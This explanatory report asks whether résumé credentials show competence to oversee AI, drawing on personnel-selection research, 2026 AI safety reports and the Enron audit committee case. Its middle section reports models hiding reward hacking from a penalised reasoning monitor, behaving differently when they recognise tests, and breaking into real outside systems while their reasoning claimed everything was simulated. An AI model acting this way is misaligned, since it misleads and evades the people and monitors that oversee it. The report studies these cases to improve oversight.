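# Résumé credentials as a measure of competence to oversee AI

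## What a résumé proxy is and how to test one

Human oversight of AI means that people check what an AI system or its developer does and step in when something goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems and calls for competent people to do it. Companies promise oversight, and investors ask about it. Those who choose the overseers mostly judge who is fit for the work from a résumé: a degree, a former job, years in the field, a certificate, or a formal title such as the "financial expert" that a US company designates on its audit committee under Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

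A résumé proxy is a fact on a résumé that stands in for a direct measure of oversight competence. In this report, oversight competence means the ability to notice that something is wrong, judge how serious it is and respond suitably. Anyone appointing a person to oversee an AI system can read the résumé in five minutes, but competence only shows later, if at all, in whether the person in charge catches the system doing something it should not.

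Relying on proxies is understandable because they are easy to check, fairly hard to fake, and easy to defend if the appointment goes badly. But a proxy could have all these advantages and still have nothing to do with competence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, still lists "Who is qualified to perform this oversight?" among the fundamental questions that need an answer.

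### Who oversees, and with what powers

An overseer is anyone who is responsible for checking an AI system or its developer and can act on what they find. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower oversight of the whole system and of compliance with rules. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can insist on that retraining.

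The powers of people who oversee AI vary with their distance from the system, so one credential is unlikely to suit all of their jobs. An operator can override an output or press a stop button. Company directors rarely see outputs. They read what management sends them, and they can ask questions, refuse to approve a launch or replace the chief executive. An outside auditor can inspect records, test controls and publish an unfavourable opinion, but usually cannot halt anything. Regulators can demand documents, impose fines and, in some fields, keep a product off the market. A judge has to wait for someone to bring a case, and can then order disclosure, exclude an expert's testimony, award damages or forbid a practice.

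### Four conditions for effective oversight

What does a person need in order to oversee well? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. On their account someone is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power**: they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test.
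- **Epistemic access**: they know enough about the situation they are deciding in, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to.
- **Self-control**: they can choose a course of action and carry it through. A sleep-deprived person may lack it, and so may someone whose mind has wandered after hours of watching self-driving vehicles do nothing unusual.
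- **Fitting intentions**: they want to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests suitable weight.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They describe it as knowing what to do and being able to do it, which makes a person more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use their powers well. They doubt that anyone could be effective without it, but competence does not give a person the power to intervene if the stop button is broken.

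A credential is evidence mainly about epistemic access. In a chart of sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, Sterz and colleagues link domain expertise to epistemic access and causal power, but not to the other two conditions. The link to causal power is narrow. An expert may know of an intervention that a novice would miss, and some licences carry legal power. For example, only licensed accountants can legally sign an audit opinion. But a doctorate in machine learning doesn't give a director an extra vote on the board.

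Finishing a doctorate takes discipline, and Sterz and colleagues link conscientiousness to self-control and fitting intentions as well as to epistemic access. A defender of credentials could therefore cite the degree as evidence of all three, but this requires a long chain of inference, from a degree to a character trait to behaviour in a different job years later. The degree is also not evidence of whether its holder has conflicts of interest in the new post.

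Even for epistemic access, a credential is only indirect evidence, because it records what someone once learned, while epistemic access concerns what they know about the system they are overseeing. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), a small design study, illustrates this gap. Four groups of three people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted, among other things, a clearer idea of their role and more insight into how the AI reached its decisions. The study did not measure whether better-qualified people caught more errors, so it is evidence only of what domain experts feel they lack.

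One way oversight can fail is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with a reliable system, because attention drifts when nothing seems to go wrong. Another is symbolic oversight, which follows the accepted procedures but could not detect or change anything important. A committee of distinguished people can provide only symbolic oversight if management controls everything they read.

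### How a test of a proxy works, and how it goes wrong

To test a proxy, researchers need a criterion, which is the outcome the proxy is supposed to predict. For someone who reviews AI safety reports, the criterion might be the share of planted errors they catch. The validity coefficient is the correlation between the proxy and later performance on the criterion, and it ranges from −1 to 1. If reviewers catch the same share of planted errors on average regardless of their years of experience, the coefficient for years of experience is zero.

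There are few good criteria for measuring competence at oversight. Planted errors are one, because the researcher knows how many there are. When no errors have been planted, an auditor who reports no problems may have missed them all, or the client may be well run.

Range restriction can make a proxy look less useful than it is. It occurs when the people in a study vary less on the predictor than the applicant pool does, which shrinks correlations (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*). In a later article, *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues cite a 1984 review of ability tests as an example. The average coefficient was 0.30 where employers had not used the test for hiring and 0.26 where they had used it and so had already turned away many low scorers.

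If researchers know how much the range has narrowed, they can correct for it. Let U be the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) among applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people hired. When employers hired on the predictor alone, the corrected coefficient is

rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With r = 0.26 and U = 1.5, this comes to 0.37. The formula cannot be used in the extreme case where every member of a panel holds a doctorate, because the doctorate then cannot correlate with anything within that panel, however much it matters.

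Reverse causation is another trap, in which the outcome brings about the credential, as when troubled firms hire experts. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 firms have poor controls and 800 have sound ones. Half of the troubled firms hire an expert, and so do a tenth of the sound ones. The experts cut the yearly failure rate from 30% to 20% in troubled firms and from 5% to 2.5% in sound ones. Yet firms with experts fail 12% of the time (22 of 180) and firms without them 8% (66 of 820), so someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that experts do harm.

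The bias can also go in the other direction, because rich and well-managed firms attract people with impressive careers more easily. Researchers try to avoid both problems by comparing firms that were similar before the appointment, or by studying appointments that a new rule required.

### What personnel selection research found

The largest body of evidence on whether résumé facts predict performance comes from personnel psychology, where researchers have spent decades correlating what employers know about applicants with how well the people they hire perform. For years the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett and colleagues revised it in 2022 and restated the new figures in a 2023 article. Performance here means overall job performance, usually as rated by supervisors.

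| Predictor | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work-sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 to 0.21 |

In a structured interview, candidates answer planned, job-related questions, while an unstructured one is closer to a conversation. In a work-sample test, candidates do part of the job, which for an AI overseer could mean finding faults planted in a safety report. Sackett and colleagues observe that job-specific measures tend to do best. They connect this to an old distinction in their field between samples of the work itself and signs of some underlying quality, and a résumé proxy is one of these signs.

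The last column of the table matters as much as the averages. A badly designed structured interview may predict little, so an employer who wants to avoid the worst case could reasonably prefer a work sample, whose results vary less between settings.

*A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) pooled 81 independent samples. Experience from before the hire correlated at 0.06 with job performance (44 samples, 11,785 people), at 0.11 with performance in training and at 0.00 with turnover. The correlation with job performance was just 0.07 even when the analysis counted only experience with relevant tasks, jobs or occupations.

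They found two exceptions, both in small subsets of studies. Experience predicted performance somewhat better for people who had just started the job, and experience with specific tasks predicted how well people did in training. The first exception could matter for an overseer who must be useful from the first week. Because Sackett and colleagues reworked existing meta-analyses, the two reviews probably share many underlying studies. Their agreement on experience is therefore not independent confirmation.

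### The dispute over the corrections

Nearly all of these figures are corrected for noise in the outcome measure. Two supervisors rating the same worker often disagree, and that noise lowers any correlation with the ratings. The correction, which is not controversial, divides the raw correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. With the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues used in 2022, a raw correlation of 0.25 becomes 0.32. For managerial jobs, where they cite a reliability of only 0.46, it would become 0.37.

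The dispute is over how to correct for range restriction, the narrowing of scores that occurs when a study includes only people who were hired. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses tested people already in the job, and they seldom recorded how much applicants had varied. Earlier reviewers took the average narrowing from studies of applicants, where employers had often hired on the test being studied, and applied it to all the studies. Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrects, because the range narrows much less when employers hire on some other basis. They recommend making no correction without a sound estimate of the narrowing, even though the result may be somewhat low.

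The critics have not accepted this. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, object that a lack of information about range restriction does not show that there was none. They would estimate the applicants' spread from national workforce norms, adjusted downwards. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, add that employers often re-test predictors already in use, and that dismissals, promotions and refused job offers narrow the range further. They write that "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates", which is a true but limited point. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, argue that if the range narrowed more for some predictors than for others, the ranking itself could mislead, which may be the most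 awkward objection to the table above.

In their reply, Sackett and colleagues reexamined the largest dataset in the dispute, a US government battery of ability tests. Hunter had estimated that applicants' scores were spread about 50% more widely than those of people in the job. Using a newer set of studies of similar size and a modest adjustment, Sackett and colleagues put the difference at 6%. For a raw coefficient of 0.26, the formula above gives 0.37 with Hunter's figure and 0.27 with theirs. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) also traces overcorrection to using national norms instead of recent local applicant pools, which lends Sackett's side some support.

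Who is right about ability tests is still an open question, but the answer hardly matters for years of experience. Applying Hunter's large correction in the same formula raises the figure for experience from 0.07 to 0.10. Even the 1998 figure was only 0.18, far below the figures for structured interviews, knowledge tests and work samples in the same summary.

The bigger worry is that these findings may not apply to people who oversee AI. The studies cover ordinary jobs, and supervisors supplied most of the performance ratings. Sackett and colleagues concede that such ratings may be an incomplete measure of performance. A company director has no supervisor in the usual sense, and a rating of overall performance could reward an overseer for being pleasant and quick to approve. Years of experience is also only one résumé proxy, so its low coefficient does not show how well a degree in the right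 subject predicts competence.

### What a correlation means for an appointment

Correlations are hard to feel. Highhouse and Brooks, in *Interpreting the magnitude of predictor effect sizes*, note that people find them more persuasive as probabilities or frequencies, and there is a neat conversion. Suppose the predictor and performance are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud. Then a person above the median on the predictor is above the median in performance with probability

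1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

The reason is geometric. We can write performance as r times the predictor plus √(1 − r²) times independent luck, all in standard units. If we plot people by predictor and luck, the points form a perfectly round cloud, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. People above the median on the predictor fill 180 degrees of the circle, and those among them who are also above the median in performance fill 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r.

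A predictor's correlation with job performance, r, can be converted into the chance that, of two randomly drawn candidates, the one who looks better on the predictor will also do the job better. This probability is 90 degrees plus the angle whose sine is r, divided by 180 degrees. For years of experience, r = 0.07 and the angle is 4 degrees, so the probability is 94/180, or about 52%, which is two percentage points better than a coin toss. For a structured interview, r = 0.42, the angle is nearly 25 degrees and the probability is about 64%. For a work sample, r = 0.33 and the probability is about 61%.

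A degree or designation is a yes-or-no fact, so it doesn't follow a bell curve, but this barely changes the result. If half the candidates hold a credential that has a correlation of 0.07 with performance, and performance in each group follows a bell curve with the same spread but a different average, about 53% of the holders are above the overall median.

Highhouse and Brooks argue that a figure like 64 per cent should be compared with hiring at random, since luck and events after the hire make perfect prediction impossible. The advantage over random hiring also grows with the number of candidates. With ten candidates, the top scorer on a predictor with a coefficient of 0.42 is expected to perform about 0.65 standard deviations above the average candidate. The expected gain from choosing the most experienced of the ten is about 0.11 standard deviations, because the coefficient for experience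 is only 0.07.

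## What an overseer needs to know to read an AI safety report

Whether a credential is a useful sign of competence depends on what the overseer has to know, and one way to find that out is to look at what overseers have to read. AI developers publish safety reports, often called system cards, on new models, and sometimes publish investigations after something goes wrong. Three such documents from autumn 2026 contain findings that an intelligent reader could easily misread, each for a different reason.

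### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Current models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read it to catch such shortcuts.

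*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts dropped by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. A competent reader would therefore ask what the 61% measures, while a reader who knows nothing about training would probably stop at that figure and conclude that the penalty worked.

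The finding depends on what fell by 61%. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61% is a fall in the frequency of hacking-related terms, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. A reader who took the 61% as a fall in mentioned shortcuts would calculate that about 35 of those were left and, with a silent share of 36.4%, about 54 shortcuts in total. That reader would wrongly conclude that the penalty had almost halved cheating, with the side effect that the model left a larger share of it unmentioned.

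The run was small, and no production model came out of it. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably did cause the model to stop talking about hacking. The comparison is weaker evidence about the 26%, because models can learn to hack more during training even without a penalty on their reasoning.

Baum (2026) gives a more general argument in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*. An agent is rewarded for finishing a task and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. The agent does better by breaking the rule whenever the extra reward exceeds the penalty times the chance of detection. With an extra reward of 5, a penalty of 20 and a 50% chance of detection (all invented numbers), the expected penalty is 10, so the agent does better by obeying.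 If training also teaches the agent to evade the monitor, and the chance of detection falls to 20%, the expected penalty is 4, so the agent does better by breaking the rule, and more training has made it less safe. This is an analysis of incentives, not an experiment, but Google's run looks like a small instance of it.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a fraction of the company's training runs had also used written reasoning by mistake, so Google's accident was not unique.

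An overseer should question good news too. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. An overseer should ask whether either company trained on anything close to the test, and whether the count included cheating that the models never mentioned.

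Hands-on work with reinforcement learning is the résumé line most likely to signal this ability, and it is much narrower than what usually counts as AI expertise. Someone with a doctorate in computer science may have studied databases, and a "head of AI" may have bought models without ever training one. A hospital manager who has watched staff game a waiting-time target might see the problem sooner than either of them, once someone explained that training can also act on written reasoning.

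### OpenAI's model and the tests it recognises

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model. It reports more signs than before that the model detected when it was being tested (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Yet OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows the model scoring about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

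The new model may be about as safe as the old one, but similar scores alone can't establish this, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose both models behave perfectly in the tests they recognise. If the old model recognised 20% of tests and misbehaved in 10% of the rest, its measured failure rate would be 8%. If the new model recognised 60% and misbehaved in 20% of the rest, it would also score 8%, although it misbehaves twice as often when it thinks the situation is real.

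A score of zero on a safety test does not establish that a model is reliable. In September, OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra* reported a test that gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The trade site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, saw such awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort.

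How much does this weaken a zero? If a model fails in none of n independent runs, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n. For 200 clean runs this is 1.5%. If the model recognised the test in 41% of them, and those runs reveal nothing about its ordinary behaviour, 118 runs remain and the limit rises to 2.5%, which is hardly a disaster. If it recognised 95% of them, only 10 runs remain and the limit is 26%.

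A competent reader would want separate results for the runs in which the model recognised the test and those in which it didn't, and would ask how the developer told them apart. In 2025 this was sometimes easy because the model said so. Nolan (2025) reported in *I think you're testing me* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told its testers it would prefer them to be honest about what was going on. If a model recognises a test without saying so, the testers have little evidence that it did.

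The most promising résumé credentials for reading a safety report come from outside AI. People who run drug trials don't tell patients which of them are getting the drug, because knowing can change how patients behave and what they report. Experimental psychologists worry about subjects guessing the purpose of a study. Either background would prompt an overseer to ask first whether the model recognized that it was being tested, but wouldn't teach them how far to trust the model's written reasoning as a record of what it noticed.

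### Anthropic's incidents and their second diagnosis

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by a partner firm, Irregular, had left them connected. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The company wrote that the models had believed, arguably with good reason, that they were in a simulation.

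Six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic took much of this back. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said. Its researchers had since rerun the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from several points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed single pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model without the earlier context, and these copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system. Anthropic now describes biased reasoning and recklessness as failures of the models themselves, in addition to the configuration error.

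The July account gives an incomplete picture of what needed fixing. From it alone, a reader would conclude that the fix was to close the connection, and a security professional might agree. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos the day after the July report, McKerchar drew the same lessons as he had from an earlier OpenAI breach, which he had called more of a containment story than an attacker story. Anthropic itself believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but its alignment researchers wrote on their blog that a model that misses the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognises the problem and acts anyway.

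A competent reader would first ask about the operation, including who checked before each run that the environment was sealed and what would have stopped the model if it wasn't. Very little would have stopped it, because Anthropic had largely relied on a single layer of defence, as it admitted in August. The reader would also ask whether the task was solvable, since models often look for a way around an impossible task.

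An overseer should next ask how thorough the investigation was. The July search covered about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident there in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. An overseer should also ask whether the company's existing monitors would have caught the behaviour. One of them flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor treated this as true too.

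Even the records behind a safety report need checking. In its investigation of the OpenAI breach, METR (2026) found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained spoofed passages, all small in scale. METR also stated what it had access to and what it might have missed, and an overseer can reasonably expect the same of any company investigating itself.

An overseer can't assume that a model always behaves better when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's simulated replays, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model treated some part of the situation as fake, so recognising a test went along with worse behaviour here.

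A career in security operations would suggest that someone can ask about isolation and monitoring. Experience investigating air accidents or hospital deaths might suggest the rarer habit of distrusting the first explanation. Neither credential is much evidence of whether someone could judge an experiment that reruns a model from the middle of an incident.

### Five kinds of knowledge

The questions fall into five kinds of knowledge. This grouping is an inference from these three documents, and nobody has tested whether people who have all five oversee better than people who don't.

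| Kind of knowledge | A question it prompts | An example |
|---|---|---|
| How models are trained | Did training act on the thing we are measuring? | In a month-long freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for faults |
| Measurement | What would make this number too high or too low? | In Anthropic's replays an automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates |
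| Operations | Who checks this, and what happens if they miss something? | Anthropic now asks test partners to verify isolation before every evaluation |
| The domain of use | What does normal activity look like here? | One monitor would have blocked only 7% of a model's actions, perhaps because the attack resembled an ordinary exercise |
| The overseer's own powers | What can I demand, delay or refuse? | METR's agreement with Anthropic lets employees share confidential information with it |

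Domain knowledge is the hardest kind to find in one person. Google's report alone covers biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Overseers also need to know what powers they have, which is the easiest requirement to forget because it has nothing to do with AI. A lawyer or an experienced director may have this knowledge when a machine-learning researcher does not.

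Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises meant to teach the model appropriate boundaries and one without. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An overseer who wanted to challenge the choice beforehand would have needed to know what the exercises were for and why a difference within the usual variation can still be real. They would also have needed the authority to delay the release.

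### General literacy or hands-on expertise

On one view, directors and officials need only enough general literacy to follow an explanation and ask sensible questions, and can rely on advisers for the rest, as boards do on many other subjects. The breadth of Google's report favours this view, since no individual could master all of it. Most of the questions above are also in plain English. Hands-on experts make mistakes too. The July diagnosis came from a company that trains frontier models, and its human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. Even in September, its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

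The case for hands-on expertise starts with the follow-up questions an overseer needs to ask after management answers. Someone who has never trained a model may not know that an incident can be rerun with altered evidence, and so won't ask for it. Advisers help only if they are independent, and management often chooses them. When advisers disagree, as Anthropic's researchers did, the overseer has to decide whom to believe.

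General literacy is probably enough for asking the first questions about a safety report. Anyone can learn in an afternoon to ask what the 61% counted, but judging the answer takes experience. Someone who doesn't answer to the developer's management needs that experience, whether a director, a regulator's employee or an adviser chosen by the overseer. A résumé will not reliably identify that person. An appointing committee could instead give candidates Google's passage with the 26% figure removed and see who asks for it.

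## Audit committee financial experts after Enron

One résumé proxy for competence has already been tested at thousands of companies. Since 2003, listed companies in the United States have had to tell investors whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. An audit committee is the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor. Like directors who read AI safety reports, its members depend on summaries of technical work by people who want it approved. Congress wrote the requirement after Enron collapsed, even though Enron's audit committee already had plenty of experts.

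### Enron's qualified directors

Enron traded energy contracts and was the seventh largest company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired its audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Its other members included Lord Wakeham, a chartered accountant and former British energy secretary, and Wendy Gramm, a former head of the federal agency that regulates futures trading. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), only one of the committee's six members appeared to lack much familiarity with complex accounting.

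Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, warned the committee as early as February 1999, at a 90-minute meeting where its partners handed out a one-page list of accounting issues, each with at least one high-risk rating. The lead partner, David Duncan, had written in his speaking notes that many of Enron's practices "push limits", and a colleague later confirmed through a lawyer that the auditors had discussed this with the committee. Nobody objected or asked for a second opinion. Andersen gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Jaedicke testified that he didn't remember the phrase "push limits", and that the auditors usually said they were comfortable when the committee asked them in private. Both accounts could be true, since Andersen called the accounting risky but still approved it.

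In June 1999 the board let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up and run a private fund, LJM1, that would do business with Enron. Fastow would profit from deals with his own employer, so the board had to waive the company's code of conduct. It did so in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. It approved a second fund that October and a third a year later. An accountant at Andersen had summed up the idea in an internal email as "Conflicts galore," a problem that took no knowledge of accounting to see.

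The audit committee was supposed to review Fastow's deals once a year. In February 2000 it spent 15 to 30 minutes on a single sheet that described eight deals in ten words or fewer each. The next year it spent about as long on a two-page list of twelve. No member asked for the approval forms, which were typically a few pages long and would have shown the key terms. One line on the second list read "Raptors I, II, III, IV". The directors later insisted they had known of only three Raptors, so a careful reader with no financial training could have asked about the fourth.

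Accounting knowledge should have helped Enron's directors with the Raptors. These were supposed to be hedges, deals in which someone else agrees to bear the loss if an investment falls in value. But the companies that had promised to cover Enron's losses depended on Enron's own shares for the money. In May 2000, the board's finance committee saw a five-page presentation that listed "Accounting scrutiny" as the first risk. During the discussion, the corporate secretary noted that the structure "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility", meaning it took losses off the income statement but left the risk with Enron. The directors approved it, and within a year Enron had used the Raptors to conceal almost $1 billion of losses. Enron took a $710 million charge against earnings when it ended them in October 2001, and went bankrupt within weeks.

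Jaedicke (2002), in *Statement of Dr. Robert K. Jaedicke*, argued that Enron's directors were deceived, and he had some evidence. Nobody told the board that other employees had stakes in Fastow's deals. On 5 February 2001, senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client and discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest. A week later, Andersen told the audit committee to expect a clean opinion on the accounts. Jaedicke also quoted Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, who had said of his own time on audit committees, "I did not know what questions to ask". Jaedicke, an accounting professor, said he agreed with Greenspan.

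The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that the directors knew enough to have demanded more, and their handling of Fastow's pay supports this. In October 2000 the finance committee wanted to know what he was earning from the funds. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, asked a company official twice for the outside income of all senior officers. He didn't name Fastow, because he wanted to avoid gossip, and when no figures came he let the matter drop. A year later, after a newspaper story, he and another director telephoned Fastow and learned that he had earned $45 million from the funds, a figure LeMaistre called "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

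Under Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, the directors had causal power, since they could have refused every one of these deals. They also had much of the epistemic access they needed. Their intentions are harder to judge, but they had reasons not to object. In 2000 each received about $350,000 in cash and equity, more than twice the average at large companies. In an opening statement at the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's hearing, *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, a senator said that 10 of the 15 most recent outside directors had conflicts of interest.

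Expertise may even have made directors more likely to admire the accounting. An Enron employee told Senate staff that one director, Norman Blake, had suggested to Fastow that Enron patent the Raptors and sell them to other companies.

Enron is a single case, and the senators picked it because it had failed. Nobody compared its board with equally distinguished ones whose companies did well. The Subcommittee nevertheless recommended that the chair of every audit committee have accounting or financial management expertise, a requirement that Jaedicke, who chaired Enron's, would have met.

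### What Section 407 requires

Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, to explain why. It doesn't require the company to appoint one. Congress left the exact definition of an expert to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC's final rule (2003) also requires a company to name its expert and state whether that person is independent of management.

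The Act pointed to a narrow definition, under which the expert should understand accounting principles, internal controls and the work of an audit committee, and have experience preparing or auditing the accounts of comparable companies. The SEC's draft of October 2002 followed this closely. Companies objected that such people were hard to recruit and that boards would have to pass over directors who suited them better, according to *Audit Committee Financial Expertise, Competing Corporate Governance Mechanisms, and Earnings Management* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2006). A legal briefing on Mondaq (2003) reported that critics feared very few people could be sure of qualifying.

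The final rule of January 2003 kept the requirements about understanding but accepted more kinds of experience. A candidate could now meet the experience requirement by having analysed or evaluated accounts, or by having actively supervised someone who prepared them.

| Background | October 2002 draft | January 2003 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor or public accountant | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Chief financial officer or controller | Qualifies | Qualifies |
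| Chief executive who supervised a finance chief | Usually doesn't | Can qualify |
| Banker or venture capitalist who analysed company accounts | Usually doesn't | Can qualify |

When the SEC asked for comments on audit committees in 2015, many respondents urged it to stop accepting supervisory experience as a qualification for the title of financial expert. One was Dennis Beresford, a former chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, who thought that too many designated experts lacked the necessary knowledge. But Wakeham, the chartered accountant on Enron's committee, would probably have qualified even under the SEC's stricter 2002 draft.

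### Whom companies named

In *Audit Committee Financial Experts*, Carcello, Hollingsworth and Neal (2006) examined the first year of disclosures and found that virtually every company disclosed whether it had an expert, but often gave little information about the person's background. Most of the designated experts had no background in accounting or finance. Companies also passed over many directors who appeared to qualify, especially if another committee member already held the title. The researchers suggest that fear of legal liability may have made some boards cautious.

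The designation is therefore an unreliable record of who knows accounting. A committee might name a retired chief executive as its financial expert rather than a former auditor who is also a member. Investors and researchers who relied on the designation would then credit the wrong person with the expertise.

The broad definition also required large companies to change very little. In *The triangular relationship between audit committee characteristics, audit input and financial reporting*, Kim, Segal and colleagues (2012) defined an expert as anyone who had held a senior accounting post, worked as an auditor or been a chief executive or chairman. Of 672 large US companies outside finance and utilities, only 33 had no such expert on the audit committee in 2002 and had added one by 2005.

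Many boards nevertheless went further than the rule required. *Audit Committee Expertise* (Szerwo, 2017) found that the average share of audit committee seats held by certified accountants and people who had worked as auditors, finance chiefs or controllers rose from 19.5% in 2002 to 36.7% in 2014. If accounting credentials improve oversight, companies' accounts should have improved.

### Share prices and accounting quality

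Investors seemed to expect a benefit from accounting expertise. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, studied 702 outside directors newly appointed to audit committees before the Act took effect. They measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that the wider market doesn't explain, over three days. Share prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts but didn't react to the appointment of other financial experts. The gain was concentrated in already well-governed companies, perhaps because a good board is more likely to act on an expert's advice.

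But share prices reflect what investors expect, and these investors were reading the same résumés. Prices would have risen just as much if investors had been wrong to think that accountants make better audit committee members. A better criterion is what happened to the companies' accounts after the appointments.

One common measure of earnings manipulation uses accruals, which are income or costs recorded before the cash has moved, such as a sale on credit. Researchers predict a company's accruals from facts such as its sales and equipment, and treat the difference between actual and predicted accruals as a sign that managers may have manipulated the figures. The measure is noisy because an unusual year can also produce unusual accruals. Carcello and colleagues studied companies on the two main US exchanges in 2003 and found fewer signs of manipulation where the designated expert had worked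 in accounting. They found no such relation for experts who were senior executives of other companies. Companies with accounting experts also departed further from normal discretionary spending, which includes research and advertising. Managers who could no longer adjust the accounts may have changed this spending to influence earnings instead, though one year of data can't establish that.

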